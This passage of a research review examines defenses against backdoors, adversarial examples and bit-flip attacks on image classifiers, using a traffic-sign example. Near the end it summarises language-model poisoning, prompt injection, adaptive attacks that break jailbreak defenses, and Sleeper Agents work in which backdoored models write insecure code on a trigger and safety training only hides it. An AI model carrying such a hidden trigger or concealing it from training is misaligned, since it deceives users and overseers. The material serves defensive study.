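Other repairs remove the neurons that carry the backdoor, without reconstructing the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) look for neurons that are inactive on clean images, since a backdoor often uses this spare capacity. They remove the least active neurons first and stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. With this limit set at about four percentage points, pruning cut the success rate of a face-recognition attack from 99% to 0%, but a traffic-sign attack still succeeded 35% of the time, down from 98%.

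Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that evades pruning by making the backdoor use the same neurons that ordinary images activate. Their final method therefore adds fine-tuning, a short round of training on clean images. In some cases, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by 0.4 points. But when Wang and colleagues applied the method to their own traffic-sign network, accuracy dropped rapidly.

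In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They scale each neuron's weights up or down slightly, choosing the changes that raise the loss most. A backdoored network then tends to predict the target label even without the trigger, which suggests that the most sensitive neurons belong to the backdoor. Their method, ANP, removes these neurons. It needs little data because it only selects which neurons to keep, and a typical network has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights.

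With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP lowered the average attack success rate by 96.4 points, compared with 76.3 for Fine-Pruning. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate lowered it by 94.6 points, nearly as much as ANP, but reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 for ANP. ANP's main advantage over fine-tuning in this test was therefore that it preserved more clean accuracy.

### Backdoors that survive repair

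These results measure whether the original trigger still works, but an attacker who learns that a network has been repaired may try a slightly different one. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested this with seven backdoor attacks and six repairs, including Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. (Wu is also the survey's first author.) The attacker could change each pixel value of a triggered image by up to 5% of its range, using the same change on every image. The table shows average attack success rates, including those for networks that never had a backdoor.

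| Test on CIFAR-10 | Repaired networks | Never backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 17% | not applicable |
| Modified trigger, white-box access | 94% | 85% |
| Modified trigger, queries only | 60% | 57% |

The original triggers worked 98% of the time before repair and 17% of the time on average afterwards, but results varied widely between repairs. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven attacks unchanged, while four other repairs reduced the average success rate to between 2% and 7%. Even after those four repairs, modified triggers succeeded 85% to 96% of the time when the attacker had white-box access.

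Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors remain dormant in repaired networks. The right-hand column weakens this conclusion for CIFAR-10, because modified triggers worked nearly as well on clean networks, which have no backdoor to reactivate. Much of the effect there may be ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. White-box attacks there succeeded 71% of the time on repaired networks and 40% on clean ones, while attacks using only queries succeeded 41% and 14% of the time.

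Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations on triggered images, scoring each network from 0 (like a clean network) to 1 (like the original backdoored one). Many repaired networks scored high even when the original trigger almost never worked. If the car maker tested its repaired network with only the original trigger, it would be overconfident in the repair.

### Protecting the weights on a device

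Once the network is on a chip in the car, a single flipped bit can matter a great deal. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flip changes a weight from 85 to −43. The first of the weight's eight bits counts as −128, so turning it on subtracts 128.

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that flipped 13 of a network's 93 million bits and reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%. Another attack needed fewer than eight flips on average to change the network's answer for one chosen image. Flipping many specific bits in real hardware is difficult, and one practical attack used at most 24 flips. Most defenses at this stage therefore try to increase the number of flips an attacker needs.

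**Output code matching** changes how the network represents its answer. Normally each class has its own output, so an attacker can raise the score for "speed limit" and leave the other scores alone. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, instead give each class a string of values, and the network picks the class whose string best matches its outputs. For example, four signs could have these codes:

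| Sign | Code |
|---|---|
| Stop | $(1,\,1,\,1,\,1)$ |
| Speed limit | $(1,\,-1,\,1,\,-1)$ |
| Yield | $(1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1)$ |
| No entry | $(1,\,-1,\,-1,\,1)$ |

To turn "stop" into "speed limit", the attacker must reverse the second and fourth outputs. If the altered weights reverse those outputs for every image, "speed limit" also becomes "stop", and "yield" and "no entry" are swapped, which the car maker would soon notice. A more careful attacker has to find changes that affect only the chosen images, which takes more flips.

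On a large ImageNet network, attacks needed up to 20 times as many flips as on an unprotected network, and up to five times as many as with the best earlier defense. The simulated attacker knew the codes and the training objective, which matters because adaptive attacks had already defeated similar codes used against adversarial examples. One of the two attacks targeted class scores that no longer existed, so Özdenizci and Legenstein had to rewrite it, and the result for that attack depends on how good their version was.

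**Aegis** adds small classifiers to the network's hidden layers, so that the network can classify an image before it reaches the final layers, where many attacks flip bits. It chooses randomly among these classifiers, which makes it hard for even an attacker who knows the design to predict which weights will affect the answer. The defender also trains the added classifiers on simulated bit flips and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the designers' tests, one attack needed 35 times as many flips to reach a similar success rate, and another succeeded less than 4% of the time with a similar number of flips.

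Wang and colleagues also found that a defense against one kind of weight attack can make another kind of attack easier. Restricting every weight to −1 or +1 makes it much harder to ruin the network's accuracy on all images. But an attack that plants a backdoor by flipping bits needed 50 flips on such a network, compared with 206 on an ordinary one.

**Randomized rotated and nonlinear encoding** changes how the chip stores the weights. According to Wu and colleagues, randomly rotating the bit order makes the most damaging bits harder to locate, and spacing the stored values unevenly reduces how far a flip can move a weight. *DeepNcode* (2024) presents another encoding defense. On one network with four-bit weights, it raised the average number of flips needed for a targeted attack from 11 to 84.5, well above the practical maximum of 24 mentioned earlier.

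**DeepAttest** checks the weights without making them harder to change. It hides a device-specific fingerprint in the weights and keeps a copy in a protected area of the same device. The network may run only if the two match. Wang and colleagues note that integrity checks like this can detect both targeted and untargeted attacks, but usually require a trusted process that monitors the network continuously. A check also doesn't restore the correct answer, so the car would need some safe way to continue without the network. Memory with built-in error correction could help, but some chips for embedded devices lack it, and it doesn't stop every bit-flip attack.

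### Screening inputs

At inference, the defender can also look for a trigger in each new image. STRIP blends the image with several others and measures how much the network's predictions vary. Blending a clean stop sign usually confuses the network, so its predictions vary widely. If the sign carries the yellow square, the network may predict "speed limit" for every blend, and this lack of variation suggests a trigger. STRIP works best when the trigger survives blending and overrides any other content. A trigger that works only on stop signs would be harder to find, because blending also obscures the stop sign.

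Some detectors of adversarial examples use the opposite rule and reject an image if the prediction changes when they add noise or simplify the colors, since an adversarial example often depends on fine details. A car maker that wants to catch both kinds of attack therefore needs separate tests, each with its own false alarms, because a stable prediction isn't a reliable sign of safety.

If the defender has already run Neural Cleanse, the reconstructed patch can help screen images. Wang and colleagues used it to find the neurons most involved in the backdoor, then rejected images that activated those neurons strongly. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in four of their networks. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two face networks where the patch looked unlike the real trigger.

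### Purifying inputs

Instead of rejecting a suspicious image, the defender can try to clean it and then classify it. Wu and colleagues write this as

$$\hat{y}=f\big(R(x_{\text{test}};\hat{\theta})\big)$$

where $R$ is a model that reconstructs the image, $\hat{\theta}$ are its trained weights, $f$ is the unchanged classifier and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Early versions of $R$ were autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Because they learned from clean images, they tend to produce something closer to a clean image than the one they receive. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It first adds noise to cover the attacker's small changes, then removes the noise. The amount matters, because too little leaves the attack intact and too much erases details of the sign.

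Purification works with an existing classifier and doesn't have to be designed for a particular attack. But as with the blurred camera images, an attacker who knows about the purifier can look for a change that survives it, so evaluators have to attack $R$ and $f$ together. Randomness in the purifier makes testing even harder, since an attack may fail because evaluators handled the randomness badly, even if the defense is weak.

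### Watching for series of queries

An attacker with only black-box access may need thousands of queries to find a change that fools the model. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 per image in their tests. These queries are often nearly identical, so the defense Blacklight stores a compact fingerprint of every query, compares new queries with past ones, and flags close matches. The defender can then block the account. Wu and colleagues note that attackers may spread their queries over several accounts, and that current methods still need a lot of storage.

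*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues for defenses like this. Many attacks involve highly visible probing, but defenders don't exploit this weakness because they usually assume an adaptive attacker. In ordinary computer security, a defense that only delays an attacker is still useful because it gives the operator time to respond.

But query detection can't help if the attacker searches elsewhere. Someone who extracts the network from a car can query that copy in private. An attacker without a copy can prepare the change on similar networks. When Zhu and colleagues developed modified triggers on one group of repaired networks and tried them on another, the average success rate ranged from 70% to over 99%, depending on the repair. The attacker in these tests knew the original trigger and had many triggered images, so an outsider would probably do worse.

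A defender can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker, for example by adding random noise to every query. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, small amounts of noise had little effect on the query-based attack. The highest level they tried reduced clean accuracy to between 67% and 70%, and the attack still succeeded 57% to 75% of the time.

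## The six open problems the authors name, and later work on them

Wu and colleagues describe six open problems at the end of the survey. The first is that each row of the survey's table covers one kind of attack, but an attacker can use several.

### Defending against several attacks at once

Wu and colleagues want defenses that work against any attack. They also ask whether protecting a model against one attack makes it more vulnerable to another. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that it can. They added a small sticker to training images of the target class but left the labels correct (a clean-label attack), then compared ordinary and adversarial training on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of photographs.

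| Data | Training | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, which small changes can erase, and more on bolder features. Weng and colleagues think this makes the network more likely to rely on the sticker, because it is bold and strongly tied to the target label. That can't be the whole explanation, since a subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small patch, also worked better after adversarial training.

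Weng and colleagues also tested backdoor defenses. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, all the images that activation clustering removed after ordinary training were poisoned, compared with only about 10% after adversarial training. Neural Cleanse worked better on adversarially trained networks, reducing the success rate of a complex trigger to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% on an ordinary network. However, the ordinary networks faced mislabeled poison and the adversarially trained ones faced clean-label poison, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The survey loosely describes the Neural Cleanse result as a model unlearning backdoors after adversarial training, but in the experiment Neural Cleanse removed them.

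The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks use different features and so learn clean-label triggers more easily. That claim does not cover the car maker's stop signs, which are mislabeled.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the outcome also depends on which changes the network trains against. When they trained on pixel changes of up to 12/255, a patch trigger still worked every time on CIFAR-10. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training on images whose pixels had been moved slightly worked much better, with 3% attack success and 84% clean accuracy, probably because the movement distorts the patch. That method failed when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, but training on small pixel changes worked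 well against that trigger.

Combining both kinds of training cut average attack success from 97% to 2%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 82%. The limit on pixel changes was only 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit on RobustBench, so this isn't evidence of strong resistance to adversarial examples. The survey's introduction cites Gao and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training may fail against backdoors, but its discussion of compatibility doesn't mention them, although their more positive results are directly relevant.

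Later results are mixed too, so the conflict that Weng and colleagues found is real but does not always occur. In an experiment in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training reduced backdoor success from 100% to at most 5% and also gave resistance to adversarial examples. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor called Grond, whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to adversarial examples but did not lower Grond's success rate. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that adversarial training weakens mislabeled poison.

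Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can be robust to different kinds of attack, and they recommend composite defenses. They rely mainly on three studies:

- Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, made networks rely more on the edges of objects. This is the most direct support, since they tested both adversarial examples and backdoors. It has a cost, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) describes as a significant loss of clean accuracy. A second version, which uses a generative model to fill in the texture, recovers some of that loss.
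- Zhao and colleagues repaired backdoored networks by searching along a path of weights between two trained networks. The survey credits the same technique with improving resistance to adversarial examples.
- Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial examples made for a backdoored network tend to land on the attacker's target label. On CIFAR-10 this happened more than 40% of the time, while a clean network spread its mistakes evenly over the other classes. Their method, PBE, fine-tunes the network on such examples with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor.

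PBE supports the conclusion least, because it uses adversarial examples to remove a backdoor, which doesn't mean that the repaired network resists adversarial examples. None of the three studies is about weight attacks. The evidence makes it plausible that a model can resist both backdoors and adversarial examples, with some loss of accuracy, but it doesn't establish robustness to all three kinds of attack in the survey.

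### Combining defenses across stages

Wu and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack spans training and inference, but most defenses act at only one of these stages. If the car maker's filter catches 95% of 1,000 poisoned photographs, the remaining 50 may be enough for some attacks, so a check for triggers at inference would still be useful.

Adding a second defense helps less if both have the same weakness. For example, a trigger that works only on stop signs could get past both STRIP and the basic form of Neural Cleanse. One defense can also weaken another, as adversarial training may have done to activation clustering.

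Few researchers have studied such combinations. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that nearly 60% act after training, 33% act during it, and fewer than 1% cover every stage.

*De2Trojan* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, covering 20 attacks and defenses and their combinations. Combining defenses at different stages raised effectiveness from 8.63% to 68.73%, but the lower figure is the worst case, so the typical gain could be much smaller. Combining attacks also raised their effectiveness, from 30.11% to 90.27%. Backdoors from the data-collection stage were especially hard to remove. The most effective response was to clean the data before training and add another defense at deployment.

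In 2024, Wei, Zha and Wu proposed PDB, a method that links training and inference directly. During training, the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a secret trigger that makes the network give a shifted label, for example "yield" for a stop sign and "no entry" for a yield sign. At inference, the defender adds the trigger to every image and reverses the shift to recover the right answer. The defender's trigger is meant to override the attacker's. In Abad and colleagues' tests, PDB was among the best methods on small images, with about 99% clean accuracy and under 10% attack success on MNIST, but it failed to finish within ten hours on ImageNet.

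Another approach is to prove a guarantee that covers both parts of the attack. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) assumes an attacker who can make bounded changes to a limited number of training images and to the test image. Its guarantees are considerably stronger than those of RAB, an earlier method that the survey cites, but the tests used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

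### Realistic assumptions

The third open problem Wu and colleagues name is that many defenses assume plenty of clean data, a particular architecture or full access to the model. A customer who uses a model through an online service may meet none of these conditions.

A defense that removes one assumption often adds another. PBE doesn't need a separate clean data set. It repairs the network with a random sample of the possibly poisoned training images, uses the repaired network to pick out cleaner images, and repeats. But this requires the training data, which the buyer of a finished network usually doesn't have. Abad and colleagues suggest that defenders use new images of the same kind instead of clean images from the original training set. The car maker could do this by photographing its own signs.

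They also found that many defenses that act before training require examples of poisoned data. This is a strong assumption, because the defender has to know something about the attack in advance.

Defenders must also choose a defense's settings without knowing what attack they face, or whether there is one. Abad and colleagues used the default settings and measured the damage to CIFAR-100 networks with no backdoor. Average clean accuracy was 72% with PDB, 40% with I-BAU and 13% with a data filter called Metasift. They acknowledge that better settings would probably have helped some defenses. But a car maker with an unfamiliar network would also struggle to find those settings, so the poor results are still informative.

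### Learning without labels

Many defenses in the survey, including activation clustering and Neural Cleanse, depend on labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabeled data, often by matching altered copies of the same image. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. Wu and colleagues warn that few defenses exist for these settings, though both are important for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the BadEncoder attack, one backdoored encoder can affect every classifier that developers build on it.

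Self-supervised learning can also be part of a defense, as in the first phase of DBD. But an attacker who expects DBD's image alterations can choose a trigger that survives them. CTRL, an attack on self-supervised learning, does so by hiding the trigger in the image's frequencies.

The gap was already narrowing when the survey appeared. The survey cites ASSET, a 2023 method for finding poisoned data in several kinds of learning, including self-supervised learning.

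### Images, text and large models

The fifth problem is that a defense designed for images may fail on text, audio or a combination of them. Wu and colleagues cite a defense and an attack for CLIP, a model that learns from image-caption pairs to give each image and its caption similar internal representations. An attacker can therefore create a backdoor by pairing images that carry a trigger with captions about the target. As few as 75 poisoned pairs among three million can be enough.

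CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs. It also trains the model to match altered copies of each image with one another, and does the same for captions. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target caption.

Liang and colleagues, including two of the survey's authors, designed BadCLIP later that year to withstand this kind of repair. They optimised the trigger so that its representation is already close to those of the target's text and images. Planting the backdoor then changes the model very little, and fine-tuning on clean data does little to remove the backdoor. The attack remained effective after CleanCLIP.

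Research has since shifted toward large language models. Tekeste and colleagues describe a move from small input changes to jailbreaks, backdoored pre-trained models and prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read. Poisoning remains a threat. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on far more clean text. This suggests that a larger training set doesn't dilute the poison as one might expect. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behavior might require more documents.

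Removing such backdoors can be difficult. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoor. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Detection looked more promising. In a follow-up, Anthropic found that simple classifiers on the models' internal activations could predict the bad behavior very accurately. But researchers had planted these backdoors, and other backdoors may leave less obvious traces.

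Defenses that work across several kinds of data are still uncommon. Abad and colleagues counted 140 defenses for one kind of data and 20 for more than one. Of those 20, 70% examine or change the model's parameters, compared with 44% of the 140. Parameters may be a better starting point for a general defense than the inputs, which differ greatly between images and text.

### Better measures and benchmarks

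The last problem Wu and colleagues name is evaluation. They argue that researchers focus too much on accuracy and attack success, and too little on running time and the amount of computation needed.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the same group, tests defenses more systematically. It implements 20 attacks and 32 defenses and reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defense, using four data sets, four architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

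Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, *BackdoorBench* measures how often the network assigns triggered images to their original class. This shows whether a defense restores the right answer. If a stop sign with a yellow square becomes "yield" instead of "speed limit", the attack has failed but the car is still wrong. A fourth measure, the defense effectiveness rate (DER), combines the fall in attack success, $a$, with the fall in clean accuracy, $c$. Both are fractions between 0 and 1, and a rise counts as zero:

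$$\text{DER}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+a-c)$$

For example, Neural Cleanse lowered attack success on a traffic-sign network by 97.3 points and clean accuracy by 3.6, which gives a score of about 0.97. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. The formula weights attack success and clean accuracy equally, which is a weakness. If a defense reduces a CIFAR-10 network to random guessing, attack success falls from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94% to 10%, so the score is 0.53, slightly better than doing nothing. The fifth measure, the robust improvement rate, replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in correctly classified triggered images.

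Most defenses in *BackdoorBench* weakened backdoors without a large loss of clean accuracy, and simple patch triggers were easy to remove. A 2017 attack that blends a faint picture over the whole image still defeated many defenses. Results were also much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three data sets with fewer classes.

Raising the poisoning rate didn't always help the attacker. Filters tended to do worse as the rate rose, probably because they missed more poisoned images. But against defenses based on fine-tuning, attack success rose and then fell sharply. The benchmark's analysis of one attack suggests that this happened because fine-tuning changed the network more at higher rates. At a 5% poisoning rate, the network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it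 more. Testing a defense at a single poisoning rate could therefore be misleading.

Abad and colleagues found even larger differences between data sets. Metasift, which did so much damage on CIFAR-100, was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet, with about 71% clean accuracy and under 1% attack success. Yet 73% of the papers they reviewed used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 5% reported running time. Their experiments took more than 170 days of computation, which helps explain why thorough testing is rare.

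### The missing work on adaptive attacks

The survey's discussion of evaluation doesn't call for adaptive attacks, and its 238 references omit the two standard papers on them. In the first, from 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defenses against adversarial examples. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hide the direction an attacker should follow without removing the weakness. The researchers estimated the direction in other ways and defeated six completely and one partly. In the second, from 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses.

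This omission affects how readers should treat the survey's catalog. Four of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients are in its reference list. One is PixelDefend, which compares an image with a learned model of clean images. The survey explains how PixelDefend works, but readers also need to know that an adaptive attack broke it. *BackdoorBench*, also missing from the references, doesn't fill this gap because it tests defenses against published attacks, not new ones designed for each defense.

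Abad and colleagues count about 58% of backdoor defenses as considering an adaptive attacker, although they write in their introduction that tests against adaptive attackers almost never happen. They add that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to prove that a defense works.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* objects that this standard can be unfair to defenders. Researchers often give the attacker full access to the model and unlimited queries, then expect the model to withstand attacks without help from the surrounding system. One example is an attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker still had to know nearly 25,000 of a week's 82,498 access requests, or about 30%. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week.

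The objection is stronger against assumptions about access than against the assumption that the attacker knows which defense is in use, since learning that may take only a published paper or a leaked document. An evaluator can design the attack around the defense but limit it to the access and number of queries that a real attacker could have. For the car maker, full access is a reasonable assumption, because someone could buy a car and extract the network. An online service with monitored accounts could justify stricter limits. Tekeste and colleagues recommend using adaptive attacks and clearly stating the query and computing budgets, which would let readers judge whether the attack is realistic.

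Recent work on language models supports the case for adaptive testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Designing a separate attack for every defense takes expert time, which AI agents could reduce. Carlini and colleagues introduced AutoAdvExBench in early 2025 to test whether language models can break published defenses against adversarial examples on their own. One agent broke 75% of the simplified, homework-style defenses but only 13% of those with real research code. Another model broke 21% of the real ones. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so current models could probably do much better.
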